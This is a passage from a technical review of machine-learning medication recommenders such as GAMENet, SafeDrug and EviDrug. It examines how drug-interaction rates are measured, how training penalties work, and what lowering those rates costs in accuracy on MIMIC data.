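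The recorded rate for MIMIC-IV is harder to establish. *Knowledge-Induced Medicine Prescribing Network for Medication Recommendation* (2023) sets its interaction threshold at 0.08 for MIMIC-III and 0.09 for MIMIC-IV. These thresholds are design choices, so the higher value for MIMIC-IV doesn't establish that its recorded rate is higher.

Logistic regression gives a better estimate of the recorded rate on MIMIC-IV, because without interaction data it roughly reproduces doctors' prescribing habits. On MIMIC-III, the GAMENet paper reports a rate of 0.0786 for logistic regression and a recorded rate of 0.0777, while the SafeDrug paper reports 0.0829 and 0.0808. On MIMIC-IV, Mu and colleagues report 0.0783 for logistic regression, and Fan and colleagues reprint a figure of 0.0732 from another paper. The recorded rate on MIMIC-IV is therefore probably 7% to 8%, at least with similar interaction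 tables and patients.

The published average sizes of doctors' prescriptions are also too low. Shang and colleagues give an average of 8.80 drugs per visit. But one of their baselines simply repeats each patient's previous prescription, and its sets average 14.77 drugs, so the recorded prescriptions must be about that large. The SafeDrug paper's average of 11.44 is too low as well. In that paper, GAMENet recommends about 27 drugs per visit, with a Jaccard score of 0.51. If doctors had ordered 11.44 drugs on a typical visit, even a set of 27 that included all of them would score only 0.42. Perhaps the published averages count a drug only once when a patient took it on several visits. Using these averages to estimate the number of flagged pairs in doctors' prescriptions would give far too low a figure.

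Yang and colleagues have 131 drug classes, which can form 8,515 pairs, and their table marks 448 of these (5.3%) as interacting. A program that picked classes at random would therefore have an expected interaction rate of 5.3%. This is lower than the doctors' 8% and SafeDrug's 5.9%, although the random prescriptions would be useless and probably dangerous.

Doctors may do worse than chance on this measure because the table is likely to mark combinations that they commonly use. People can report a side effect for a pair of drugs only if someone takes both. Chok and colleagues leave the interaction rate out of their main results partly for this reason. They point out that many marked combinations appear in real prescriptions, and that a model that strictly avoids them may contradict normal practice.

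They instead report a variant that counts only flagged pairs absent from the test prescriptions. This removes the penalty for following common practice, but it also treats every combination that doctors ordered as acceptable, including any mistakes.

### Comparing rates between papers

The same model can have very different rates in different papers. The table below gives three sets of results for four models on MIMIC-IV. COGNet is the model from *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation*, and MICRON is a 2021 model that predicts how a prescription should change between visits. The last column contains the results that Fan and colleagues reprint.

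| Model | Mu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Reprinted by Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 0.0604 | 0.0567 | 0.0689 |
| MICRON | 0.0691 | 0.0631 | 0.0502 |
| GAMENet | 0.0898 | 0.0684 | 0.0718 |
| COGNet | 0.0911 | 0.0553 | 0.0866 |

SafeDrug has the lowest interaction rate of the four models in the first column, COGNet in the second and MICRON in the third. COGNet has the highest rate in the first and third columns.

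The papers don't contain enough detail to explain each difference, but several causes are likely. Mu and colleagues use 131 drug classes and Li and colleagues use 201, so their interaction tables can't be identical. For most models, Li and colleagues also recommend every class with a probability of at least 0.3, while the more usual cut-off is 0.5. A lower cut-off adds lower-probability classes to the recommended sets, which can raise or lower the interaction rate.

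The choice of patients also has a large effect on the rate. Li and colleagues trained and tested their own model separately on three hospital databases, using the same source of interactions each time. The model's rate was 0.0522 on MIMIC-IV, 0.1043 on data from Northwestern's intensive-care units and 0.1181 on SICdb, an intensive-care database from Salzburg. The patients, the drugs in use and the way each database records them all differed, so the higher rates aren't evidence that the model was less safe at those hospitals.

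Rates based on different kinds of interaction table are even harder to compare. Jiang and colleagues derive theirs from DrugBank, so it can't be compared with the TWOSIDES-based figures above. Fan and colleagues' model has a rate more than twice as high when measured by active ingredient as when measured by drug class. They warn against comparing the two numbers because the ingredient table marks a much larger share of its pairs as interacting.

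Comparisons within one paper are more reliable if every model is tested on the same patients, with the same drug classes, interaction table and formula. Even then, models can recommend different numbers of drugs, so a fair comparison needs the count of flagged pairs as well as the rate.

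## How models are trained to lower the rate

Doctors' prescriptions contain flagged drug pairs, so a model that learns only from recorded prescriptions also learns to recommend those pairs. Shang and colleagues saw this while training GAMENet, when accuracy and the interaction rate often rose together. Developers have tried two remedies, and GAMENet uses both. One is to build the interaction table into the numbers that represent each drug inside the model. The other is to add an interaction penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

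### The interaction table as a graph

GAMENet uses two graphs in which each point is a drug class. The interaction graph links two classes if the interaction table marks them as interacting. The co-prescription graph links two classes if doctors have ordered them together, and the link counts for more if many different drug combinations include both.

Each class starts with a vector, a list of 64 numbers, for each graph. A step called a graph convolution then replaces the vector with a weighted mix of itself and its neighbours' vectors. GAMENet does this twice, so a class also picks up information from its neighbours' neighbours. If Z₁ holds the results for the co-prescription graph and Z₂ those for the interaction graph, the model combines them as

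M = Z₁ − βZ₂

where β sets the weight of the interaction graph. M has one row per drug class. The model compares the patient's vector with every row and uses the best-matching rows, along with the drugs from similar earlier visits, to predict the prescription.

The subtraction cannot by itself steer the model away from interacting drugs. The last step in computing Z₂ is multiplication by a table of learned weights. Reversing the sign of every weight turns the minus into a plus, so training can produce either. Only the training loss encourages the model to use the interaction graph to avoid interactions.

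Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Context-Aware Safe Medication Recommendations with Molecular Graph and DDI Graph Embedding*, object to using graph convolution for drug interactions because it mixes linked points and so makes them more alike. That suits a social network, where two people with a friend in common are likely to be friends, but drug interactions don't have this property, called transitivity.

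Their example is the heart drug digoxin. They write that digoxin taken with estrogens causes breast growth in men and raises the risk of breast and uterine cancer, and that thyroid preparations may weaken the response to digoxin. They describe estrogens and thyroid preparations as harmless together. A graph convolution mixes part of digoxin's vector into the vectors of both, which makes them more similar, so the model may wrongly predict that the two interact. The example is imperfect because oral estrogens can raise the dose of thyroid hormone that a woman with an underactive thyroid needs. Still, two drugs that both interact with a third don't necessarily interact with each other.

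Their model, Carmen, therefore subtracts the neighbours' vectors instead of adding them. The basic form of this update is

X′ = (I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)) X

Here X holds the drugs' vectors, A is the interaction table, I is the identity matrix and D lists how many partners each drug has. The formula takes each drug's vector and subtracts the vectors of its partners, after dividing each partner's vector by the square root of the product of the two drugs' partner counts.

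Suppose each vector is a single number and these three drugs are the whole graph. Digoxin has two partners and the others have one each, so every subtraction uses a factor of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| Round | Digoxin | Estrogens | Thyroid preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −0.83 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Digoxin moves away from both estrogens and thyroid preparations, while the distance between those two stays at 0.20. This contradicts the proof Chen and colleagues offer that any two drugs end up farther apart than they started. The exception suits their purpose, though, because these two drugs should stay close.

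Carmen scores each drug by how similar its vector is to the patient's, so two drugs with very different vectors are unlikely to both score highly. Its training loss contains no interaction penalty.

Chen and colleagues don't report the interaction rate, so it is unclear whether this lowers it. Like Chok and colleagues, they count only flagged pairs that never occur in the test prescriptions. On this count, Carmen differed very little from a version with an ordinary graph convolution. Carmen recommended no such pairs in 20 runs, and the other version recommended one in 19 of the 20.

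### Penalizing flagged pairs

The standard interaction penalty is

L_DDI = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for drug class i, and Dᵢⱼ is 1 if the table marks classes i and j as interacting and 0 otherwise. A flagged pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 adds 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, because the sum counts it in both orders. The penalty uses probabilities because the recommended set changes only when a probability crosses the cut-off, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

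GAMENet uses this penalty only some of the time. During training, it calculates the interaction rate of each patient's recommended drugs, s′, and compares it with a target rate, s, of 0.05. At or below the target, it trains on accuracy alone. Above the target, it chooses at random. With probability

exp(−(s′ − s)/T)

it trains on the penalty alone, and otherwise on accuracy alone. T, the "temperature", starts at 0.5, and the program repeatedly multiplies it by 0.85 so that the penalty fades as the model settles.

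Oddly, this rule makes the model less likely to learn from the penalty when its recommendations have a higher interaction rate. At the start, the penalty applies with probability 0.98 for a patient with a rate of 6% and 0.74 for a patient with a rate of 20%. After 20 cuts in the temperature, the probabilities fall to 0.60 and 0.0004.

The published algorithm also lowers the temperature after every patient, which would nearly eliminate the penalty within about 40 of the roughly 170,000 training steps. The actual program probably lowers it once per epoch (one pass through the training data).

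### SafeDrug's target rate

Yang and colleagues replaced the random choice with a weight that depends on how far a patient's rate exceeds the target. SafeDrug's loss is

L = β[αL_bce + (1 − α)L_multi] + (1 − β)L_DDI

This β is unrelated to GAMENet's. The two accuracy terms are

L_bce = −Σᵢ [mᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

L_multi = Σ max(0, 1 − (pᵢ − pⱼ)) / n

where mᵢ is 1 if the doctors ordered class i and 0 if they didn't, and n is the number of classes. L_bce is large when the model gives an ordered class a low probability or another class a high one. L_multi compares every ordered class i with every other class j that the doctors didn't order, and it falls as the gap between their probabilities grows. The paper sets α to 0.95, so L_bce dominates.

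The controller sets β from the patient's interaction rate, r:

β = 1 if r ≤ γ

β = max{0, 1 − (r − γ)/K} if r > γ

The target rate γ is 0.06 in the main experiments, and K is 0.05. Yang and colleagues borrowed the idea from controllers that keep machines at a set temperature or speed by correcting in proportion to the error.

β is 0.8 at a rate of 7% and 0.6 at 8%, which is about the doctors' average. From 11% upwards it is 0, and the recorded prescription has no effect on training for that patient. Small sets of drugs easily reach this level. Four drugs form six pairs, so one flagged pair makes the rate 17%.

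The final rate can exceed the target, although the paper describes the target as an upper bound. Targets of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 produced rates of 0.0073, 0.0152, 0.0254 and 0.0301, while models with targets from 0.04 to 0.08 stayed below their targets. The controller acts only during training, and nothing afterwards checks the set of drugs recommended to a new patient. SafeDrug also restricts part of its network to links between drugs and fragments of their molecules. Removing that restriction raised the rate only from 0.0589 to 0.0652, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the reduction.

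Other versions of SafeDrug may weight the penalty differently. PyHealth, an open-source library of healthcare models, divides the penalty by the square of the number of classes, which is 17,161 for 131 classes. It also averages the accuracy loss over classes and patients. Relative to accuracy, its penalty is therefore 131 times weaker than the published one when the model trains on one patient at a time, and about half as strong in batches of 64. The library leaves out L_multi and sets the default target rate at 0.08, roughly the rate in doctors' prescriptions. A researcher who uses these defaults as a baseline is testing a model that restricts interactions much less than the one in the paper.

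### What the penalty does to a single drug

Training adjusts the model according to the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as a probability changes. In L_DDI, drug i appears twice with each flagged partner, once in each order, so its gradient is

∂L_DDI/∂pᵢ = 2 Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ pⱼ

Suppose a drug has three flagged partners, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its gradient is 2 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 4.8. The gradient would be the same for an antibiotic treating pneumonia as for a sleeping pill, because the formula does not include the patient's need for the drug.

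Only the accuracy terms reflect a patient's need for a drug, and only if the doctors ordered it. They also reflect the drug's importance only crudely, because L_bce gives every class the same weight. At equal predicted probabilities, missing an antibiotic adds no more to the loss than missing a laxative.

The penalty and L_bce both act on the score x, which the model turns into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The push on the score is the gradient with respect to p multiplied by p(1 − p). If the drug has a probability of 0.6, the penalty pushes its score down by 4.8 × 0.24 = 1.15. If the doctors ordered it, L_bce pushes the score up by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With SafeDrug's weights, the downward push is larger once the patient's interaction rate is a little over 7%, which is below the doctors' average.

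The factor p(1 − p) is small when a probability is close to 0 or 1, so the penalty barely changes the score of a drug that the model is nearly certain about. In a flagged pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the downward pushes on the scores are 0.11 and 0.43 respectively, so the drug with the lower probability tends to be dropped. Models are usually most certain about drugs that doctors order routinely, so the penalty probably favours those drugs over a less common one that a particular patient needs.

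The penalty applies more often to a drug class with many flagged partners. The 448 flagged pairs in SafeDrug's table give each class 6.8 partners on average, but Yang and colleagues don't rank the classes by number of partners. In GAMENet's data, only 123 of the 145 classes appear in the interaction source. The other 22 have no flagged partners, so the penalty never applies to them, even if they are dangerous in combination.

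Avoiding a flagged pair can mean leaving out drugs for a diagnosed condition. For the patient with brain cancer, high blood lipids and gout, GAMENet avoided the pair N02B and C10A at the first visit by leaving out C10A, the lipid-lowering drugs. It kept another flagged pair, A01A (mouth preparations) and N03A (epilepsy drugs). Shang and colleagues link that pair to allergic bronchitis and attribute its inclusion to the trade-off between effectiveness and safety. The penalty does not measure which pair was more dangerous for this patient, which a doctor would want to know.

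### One training step by hand

The full calculation below uses the invented woman with pneumonia. To keep it short, assume that the nine drug classes in her table are the only ones and that the model trains on this visit alone. Suppose the interaction table marks two pairs: C03C with A02B (strong diuretics and ulcer drugs), and C10A with J01F (cholesterol drugs and macrolides).

The model recommends six classes, which form 15 pairs. Only C03C with A02B is a flagged pair in this set, because J01F has a probability of 0.41 and misses the cut-off. The calculation is then:

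- r = 1/15 = 0.067
- β = 1 − (0.067 − 0.06)/0.05 = 0.87, using the unrounded rate
- L_bce = 4.77
- L_multi = 1.27
- L_DDI = 2 × (0.90 × 0.64 + 0.58 × 0.41) = 1.63
- L = 0.87 × (0.95 × 4.77 + 0.05 × 1.27) + 0.13 × 1.63 = 4.20, again with unrounded weights

The antibiotic J01F adds to the penalty even though the model didn't recommend it. The accuracy terms push its score up by 0.49 and the penalty pushes it down by 0.04, so the net push is 0.45 upwards. That is the right direction, since the doctors ordered the drug.

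Suppose the table also flags B01A (drugs against blood clots) with A02B (ulcer drugs). Two of the 15 pairs are then flagged, so the rate is 13.3%, and β falls to 0. The table below gives the net push on each class that has a flagged partner. A positive number raises the score.

| Class | Ordered | Probability | One flagged pair in the set (β = 0.87) | Two flagged pairs in the set (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
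| B01A | yes | 0.93 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| C03C | yes | 0.90 | +0.07 | −0.12 |
| A02B | no | 0.64 | −0.59 | −0.84 |
| C10A | yes | 0.58 | +0.32 | −0.20 |
| J01F | yes | 0.41 | +0.45 | −0.28 |

Dropping A02B, which the doctors didn't order, would remove both flagged pairs from the recommended set. Training pushes its score down most strongly, but the model also learns to lower the score of the antibiotic J01F because of an additional interaction between two other classes.

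If each score moved by a tenth of these amounts, the probability of J01F would rise from 0.41 to 0.42 in the first case and fall to 0.40 in the second. In a real network the scores share weights and can't move independently, so these numbers show only whether training tends to raise or lower the probability. Each change is small, but training repeats the process over thousands of patients.

### EviDrug's adjustable penalty

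Li and colleagues train their model, EviDrug, in three stages of 20 epochs each. They first train a main network to match recorded prescriptions, then a small second network to correct the main network's scores. They add an interaction penalty only in the third stage, applying it to the second network while the main one stays fixed.

The loss in the last stage is

L = L_pred + λ(R − ε)

L_pred measures accuracy. R is a smooth version of the interaction rate, in which each class has a selection weight q between 0 and 1 that equals 0.5 at the cut-off. The target ε is 90% of the model's own rate at the start of the stage. After each epoch, the program measures the rate r of the actual recommended sets, using one visit per training patient, and updates the weight of the penalty:

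λ_new = λ + η(r − ε)

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment, and the program keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. The penalty gets stronger while the rate is above the target and weaker once the rate falls below it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adjustable penalties aren't new, since SafeDrug has one and MoleRec, a 2023 model, changes the weight gradually during training.

Unlike SafeDrug, EviDrug never switches off the accuracy term. The second network can change the odds of a drug class by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. With EviDrug's cut-off of 0.3, any class that the main network gives a probability above 0.76 stays in the set, however many flagged partners it has. This protects drugs with strong support in the patient's record, but if both drugs of a truly dangerous pair are above 0.76, the penalty can't remove either one.

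EviDrug's penalty also acts differently on individual drugs, because it targets the rate and not the sum of flagged pairs. Li and colleagues show that its gradient for a drug is proportional to

u − Rv

where u is the total selection weight of the drug's flagged partners and v is the total weight of all the other drugs. Take a drug whose three flagged partners have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that u is 2.4. If v is 20 and R is 0.08, the result is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, and the penalty lowers the drug's score. For a drug with no flagged partners, the result is 0 − 1.6 = −1.6. At the same selection weight, the penalty raises that drug's score twice as strongly as it lowers the other's.

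In a longer prescription, where v is 40, the drug with three flagged partners has a result of 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8, so the penalty now raises its score too, even though its flagged partners haven't changed. SafeDrug's penalty, by contrast, can only lower a drug's score.

Adjusting the weight λ automatically seems to be mostly a convenience. On MIMIC-IV, the adjustable weight gave a rate of 0.0522, while a fixed weight of 0.1 gave 0.0491 with almost the same accuracy. On the Northwestern data, a fixed weight of 0.05 also gave a slightly lower rate, 0.1010 against 0.1043. A fixed weight of 1 was too strong. In all nine runs, the penalized models failed the selection rules, leaving the version from before the penalty. The adjustable weight also starts at 1, but it produced an acceptable model in every run, so developers don't have to find a suitable value for each hospital.

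## The trade-off with predictive accuracy

A model with a perfect accuracy score reproduces every recorded prescription, including the flagged pairs, so its interaction rate can't be lower than the doctors'. In practice, how much accuracy a model loses by lowering its interaction rate depends partly on how many mistakes it already makes.

### Why a lower rate means departing from the record

A model that reproduced every recorded prescription in SafeDrug's test data would have a Jaccard score of 1 and an interaction rate of 0.0808, the same as the doctors' rate. Any model with a lower rate must differ from the doctors' prescriptions for some patients, so its Jaccard score would be below 1.

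Suppose doctors ordered the earlier set of 20 classes, in which 15 of the 190 pairs are flagged. A model that leaves out the class with six flagged pairs lowers the rate from 7.9% to 5.3%, but it can match at most 19 of the 20 classes, which caps its Jaccard score at 0.95. If it replaces that class with one the doctors didn't order, the score is 19/21, or 0.90. Adding five classes that have no flagged interactions to the full set gives a similar rate, 5.0%, but a lower score of 20/25, or 0.80.

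Removing all the flagged pairs would lower the score further. If no class appears in more than six of the 15 pairs, the model must drop at least three classes to eliminate them all, so its score can't exceed 17/20, or 0.85.

The size of the conflict also depends on the interaction table. *MMM* (2025), which presents a recommender for 250 medications, reports an interaction rate of 25.09% in doctors' recorded prescriptions on MIMIC-III. This is three times the doctors' rate under SafeDrug's table, although the doctors worked at the same hospital. *MMM*'s table marks 4,918 pairs as interacting, or 15.8% of all possible pairs, compared with 5.3% in SafeDrug's. To reach a rate of 6%, a model would have to go about three quarters below the doctors' rate with *MMM*'s table and about a quarter below it with SafeDrug's.

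### How prediction errors hide the cost

Real models have Jaccard scores of around 0.5, so a cap of 0.95 rarely matters directly. Suppose a model and the doctors each choose 20 classes and agree on 14. The two sets cover 26 classes in total, so the Jaccard score is 14/26, or 0.54. If the model drops a class that the doctors ordered, the score falls to 13/26, or 0.50. If it drops one that they didn't order, the score rises to 14/25, or 0.56.

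An interaction penalty can therefore improve accuracy if it mostly removes the model's mistakes. In this example, dropping a class raises the expected score if the probability that the doctors ordered it is below 14/39, or about 36%. A perfect model has no mistakes to remove, so the penalty can only lower its accuracy.

This is also why one model can beat another on both measures. Yang and colleagues report that SafeDrug reduced the interaction rate by 19.43% and raised the Jaccard score by 2.88%, though against different baselines. The first figure is relative to LEAP, which had the lowest interaction rate among the earlier methods (0.0731), and the second is relative to GAMENet, which had the highest Jaccard score (0.5067).

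Comparing SafeDrug with the strongest rival on each measure is the stricter choice. Its Jaccard score is 15% higher than LEAP's, and its interaction rate is 32% lower than GAMENet's. But these models differ in many ways besides how they handle interactions. SafeDrug may be better at predicting prescriptions for other reasons, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy it lost by lowering the rate.

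In Li and colleagues' comparison of thirteen methods, EviDrug has both the highest Jaccard score and the lowest interaction rate on MIMIC-IV. On the other two databases, it is still the most accurate, but other models have lower rates. On the Northwestern data, for example, SafeDrug has a rate of 0.0802 and a Jaccard score of 0.3100, while EviDrug has 0.1043 and 0.4515. To measure how much accuracy is lost by lowering the rate, researchers need to change how strongly a single model avoids interactions and keep everything else the same.

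### What stricter targets cost

Yang and colleagues did this by training a separate version of SafeDrug for each of nine target rates. The table gives their results for five of those rates. The last column is estimated, as before, from the interaction rate and the average set size.

| Target rate | Interaction rate | Average number of classes | Jaccard score | Estimated flagged pairs per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
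| 0.08 | 0.0722 | 20.75 | 0.5250 | 14.8 |
| 0.06 | 0.0589 | 19.91 | 0.5213 | 11.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.0381 | 18.87 | 0.5083 | 6.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.0254 | 17.64 | 0.4741 | 3.7 |
| 0.00 | 0.0073 | 13.82 | 0.4198 | 0.6 |

Lowering the target from 0.08 to 0.06 reduces the interaction rate by 18% and the Jaccard score by 0.0037. That loss is barely larger than the standard deviation of 0.0030 in the paper's main results, so it may be partly noise. Further reductions lower the score much more. Each percentage point off the interaction rate lowers the Jaccard score by about 0.03 between targets of 0.02 and 0, compared with about 0.003 between 0.08 and 0.06.

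The average set also shrinks by seven classes between the loosest target and the strictest. The F1 scores, 0.6794 and 0.5743, allow a rough estimate of how many of those classes the doctors had ordered. F1 is twice the number of matching classes divided by the combined size of the recommended and ordered sets. If doctors ordered 20 classes on average, the number of matches falls from 13.8 to 9.7, a loss of about four. The loss is also about four if they ordered 16 or 24. By this estimate, doctors had ordered more than half of the classes that the strictest model drops.

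A smaller set of drugs can by itself lower the Jaccard score, so it helps to measure the trade-off with the set size fixed. Agarwal and colleagues did this on MIMIC-III, using drug scores from FLAME, a recommender based on a language model, without retraining it. For each visit, an optimization program chose the set with the highest total score, subject to a fixed number of drugs and a limit on flagged pairs. The sets averaged 26.78 drugs throughout.

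As the limit tightened, the interaction rate fell from 0.1176 to 0.0928 and then to 0.0754, while the Jaccard score fell from 0.4207 to 0.4112 and then to 0.4027. With a finer series of limits, the Jaccard score again fell faster at lower interaction rates. It dropped by 0.0071 when the rate was reduced from 0.12 to 0.10, and by 0.0139 when the rate was reduced from 0.08 to 0.06. Smaller sets can't explain these losses.

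Some of the lost accuracy comes from how a program removes flagged pairs. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a simpler method that finds a flagged pair, drops the drug with the lower score, and repeats until the set meets the limit. It then fills the gaps with the highest-scoring drugs that still fit. At the strictest limit, this method had almost the same interaction rate as the optimization program but a Jaccard score of only 0.3790.

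Before either method changed anything, the average set contained about 15.2 drugs that the doctors had ordered. The simpler method removed 2.04 of these and added 0.81 others that the doctors had ordered, a net loss of 1.23. The optimization program removed 1.36 and added 0.80, a net loss of 0.56, so more than half of the simpler method's loss was avoidable.

The loss of accuracy may also occur mainly in patients whose recorded prescriptions have high interaction rates. Yang and colleagues repeated their test after removing visits with low rates, and SafeDrug's accuracy fell as they removed more of them. They suggest that SafeDrug recommends fewer drugs for patients whose doctors ordered many flagged pairs, so its recommendations match those doctors' prescriptions less often.

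This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Short prescriptions easily reach high interaction rates, and in the same analysis SafeDrug was less accurate when visits with few drugs were included. A model without a penalty might show a similar pattern, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

### Switching interaction control on and off

Chen and colleagues ran each model five times with its interaction component and five times without it. Carmen's component is the encoding that moves the vectors of interacting drugs apart. They also tested Carmen with SafeDrug's penalty in place of the encoding. The table gives the Jaccard scores.

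| Model and component | MIMIC-III without | MIMIC-III with | MIMIC-IV without | MIMIC-IV with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen, interaction encoding | 0.5313 | 0.5267 | 0.5027 | 0.5006 |
| Carmen, penalty | 0.5313 | 0.5323 | 0.5027 | 0.5049 |
| GAMENet, penalty | 0.5093 | 0.5159 | 0.4750 | 0.4784 |
| SafeDrug, penalty | 0.5042 | 0.5035 | 0.4852 | 0.4857 |

Carmen's encoding lowered accuracy on both databases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the conflict described above, since the recorded prescriptions contain flagged pairs. The penalty hardly affected SafeDrug's accuracy and improved GAMENet's.

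They suggest that GAMENet benefits because it has no information about drug molecules, so interaction data adds new information. GAMENet may also benefit because it recommends very large sets, about 27 classes in the SafeDrug paper. A penalty that removes some of its many wrong classes would raise the Jaccard score, as in the example with 14 matches.

Without interaction rates for the different versions, these results don't establish that GAMENet and SafeDrug lowered their rates with no loss of accuracy. A penalty that didn't reduce accuracy may also have had little effect on the recommendations. Chok and colleagues later measured an interaction rate of 0.0875 for Carmen on MIMIC-III, the highest of the eleven methods they compared. Logistic regression's rate was 0.0750. Carmen's encoding therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat without producing a low interaction rate.

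Li and colleagues provide a better test because they report both measures. They continued training the same partly trained model for the same number of epochs, with either no penalty or EviDrug's adjustable penalty.

| Database | Jaccard without penalty | Jaccard with penalty | Rate without penalty | Rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.4995 | 0.4988 | 0.0574 | 0.0522 |
| Northwestern | 0.4513 | 0.4515 | 0.1127 | 0.1043 |
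| SICdb | 0.4978 | 0.4950 | 0.1260 | 0.1181 |

The penalty reduced the interaction rate by 6% to 9%, and the Jaccard score changed by less than 0.003. However, the selection rules made a large loss of accuracy unlikely. A trained version qualified only if its Jaccard and F1 scores on the validation patients had fallen by no more than 0.005 and its PRAUC by no more than 0.002. The program chose the qualifying version with the lowest interaction rate.

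The experiment therefore measures how far the drug-interaction rate can fall with at most a small loss of accuracy. It shows little about larger reductions because the target was only 10% below the starting rate.

The rate also fell without the penalty, probably because the selection rules picked the version of the model with the lowest rate. On MIMIC-IV, the rate was 0.0595 before the final stage of training, 0.0574 after that stage without the penalty, and 0.0522 after it with the penalty. The final rate with the penalty was therefore 9% lower than without it. Comparing the final model with the starting one gives a 12% reduction, but that includes the fall that occurred without the penalty.

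The results for EviDrug and SafeDrug both show that, at the accuracy of these models, a modest reduction in the interaction rate only slightly reduces agreement with doctors. The SafeDrug and FLAME results suggest that the loss of agreement becomes larger as the limit on interactions tightens.

### Whether disagreement with doctors is a loss

In all of these cases, lower accuracy means less agreement with the recorded prescription. In the 20-class example, the Jaccard score is 0.95 whichever class the model leaves out. That class might be a sedative that someone forgot to stop, in which case the patient is probably better off without it, or the only antibiotic for a severe infection, in which case the patient could die.

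Saxena and Shibata (2026) acknowledge in *GraphDiffMed* that accuracy scores reflect how clinicians prescribe and don't establish that the treatment was the best. They also argue that some drug pairs flagged as interacting are necessary in intensive care, and that staff manage the risk by monitoring the patient, adjusting doses and spacing the drugs apart.

This argument helps their own model, GraphDiffMed, which has the highest Jaccard score of the ten methods they compare on MIMIC-III but not the lowest interaction rate. Here are the five most accurate models for which they report an interaction rate.

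| Model | Jaccard score | Interaction rate | Average number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDiffMed | 0.5577 | 0.0718 | 22.10 |
| CIDGMed | 0.5526 | 0.0684 | 22.47 |
| SHAPE | 0.5513 | 0.0677 | 20.99 |
| DAPSNet | 0.5469 | 0.0657 | 21.07 |
| PROMISE | 0.5326 | 0.0653 | 19.76 |

Among these five models, a higher Jaccard score always comes with a higher interaction rate. LEAP, a much weaker model, does worse than all five on both measures, with a Jaccard score of 0.4526 and an interaction rate of 0.0762. The trade-off is easier to see among models of similar quality, but five models are too few to prove much.

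Saxena and Shibata are right that a low rate can result from leaving out needed drugs, but their evidence for this is weak. They say that the lower accuracy of their baseline, an earlier design with a rate of 0.0711, indicates that it recommends too little. But the baseline recommends 22.24 classes on average, slightly more than GraphDiffMed, and the difference between the two models' rates is small enough to be noise. They also did not check whether doctors would consider the flagged pairs in GraphDiffMed's recommendations necessary.

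Chok and colleagues left the interaction rate out of their main results. They note that real prescriptions contain flagged pairs, and they object that TWOSIDES defines side effects by statistical association. They conclude that the rate "may not be a meaningful or comprehensive metric" for safety in these databases.

The rates are in their appendix, and they don't favour the paper's own model, HiRef, which trains without an interaction penalty.

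| Model | MIMIC-III Jaccard | MIMIC-III rate | MIMIC-IV Jaccard | MIMIC-IV rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRef | 0.4832 | 0.0782 | 0.4989 | 0.0924 |
| GAMENet | 0.4710 | 0.0790 | 0.4795 | 0.0773 |
| SafeDrug | 0.4643 | 0.0624 | 0.4351 | 0.0659 |

On MIMIC-IV, seven of the ten rival methods have a lower interaction rate than HiRef, so leaving the rate out of the main table makes HiRef look better. However, HiRef's score does not affect whether the objection to the rate is valid.

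The same results only partly match SafeDrug's win over GAMENet on both accuracy and interaction rate. SafeDrug still has the lower rate, but GAMENet is more accurate on both databases. The difference in accuracy is small compared with the margins of error on MIMIC-III but clear on MIMIC-IV.

Chok and colleagues also weighted each flagged pair by a confidence score from TWOSIDES. This roughly halved the rates, but SafeDrug's stayed below HiRef's on both databases. The score reflects confidence in the statistical association rather than the severity of the interaction, so the weighted rate still doesn't indicate which pairs are dangerous.

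### Counting only "adverse" pairs

Chen and colleagues count only the flagged pairs that never occur in the test prescriptions, which they call "adverse". Carmen recommended one adverse pair in 17 of 20 runs without its interaction encoding, and none with it. The encoding also lowered Carmen's Jaccard score on MIMIC-III by 0.0046.

That benefit may not hold in other tests. Chok and colleagues report adverse pairs as a rate, and found 0.00026 for Carmen on MIMIC-III, about twice SafeDrug's 0.00012. The two papers selected their patients differently, which may explain why Carmen's result is no longer zero.

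SafeDrug's ordinary interaction rate in the same test was 0.0624. If both rates are shares of all recommended pairs, about one in 520 of its flagged pairs is adverse. Patients who each receive 20 drug classes would then have about 12 flagged pairs each, but only one adverse pair for every 44 patients. A reader who saw only the adverse rate would conclude that SafeDrug hardly ever recommends a dangerous combination.

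But the adverse count excludes any drug pair that a doctor prescribed in the test data, whether or not the pair is safe for other patients. If one doctor orders potassium with spironolactone for a patient with healthy kidneys and checks the patient's blood every day, the model can recommend both drugs to every patient, including those with kidney failure, without adding to the count. Conversely, a pair can be absent from the test prescriptions because both drug classes are rare, and recommending it then counts as adverse even if the combination is harmless.

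The count also depends on how many prescriptions are in the test data. Chok and colleagues used 14,126 visits from MIMIC-III and 115,971 from MIMIC-IV. The adverse rate is lower on MIMIC-IV for ten of their eleven methods. Logistic regression's adverse rate falls from 0.00032 to 0.00010, even though its ordinary interaction rate rises from 0.0750 to 0.0877.

The databases differ in their patients and prescribing habits, so the number of visits may not be the whole explanation. But more visits make it more likely that some doctor ordered a given flagged pair, which removes the pair from the count. A model's adverse rate can therefore fall when researchers enlarge the test set, even if the model recommends the same drugs.

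## What flagged pairs do to patients: harm and benefit

Interaction rates are calculated from lists of drugs, so finding out what the listed pairs do to people requires reading patients' charts. Australian researchers did this on a large scale and found that very few potential interactions had injured anyone. Clinical trials of particular pairs have also shown, as chart reviews can't, that some combinations with warnings in reference works benefit patients.

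### From listed pair to injury

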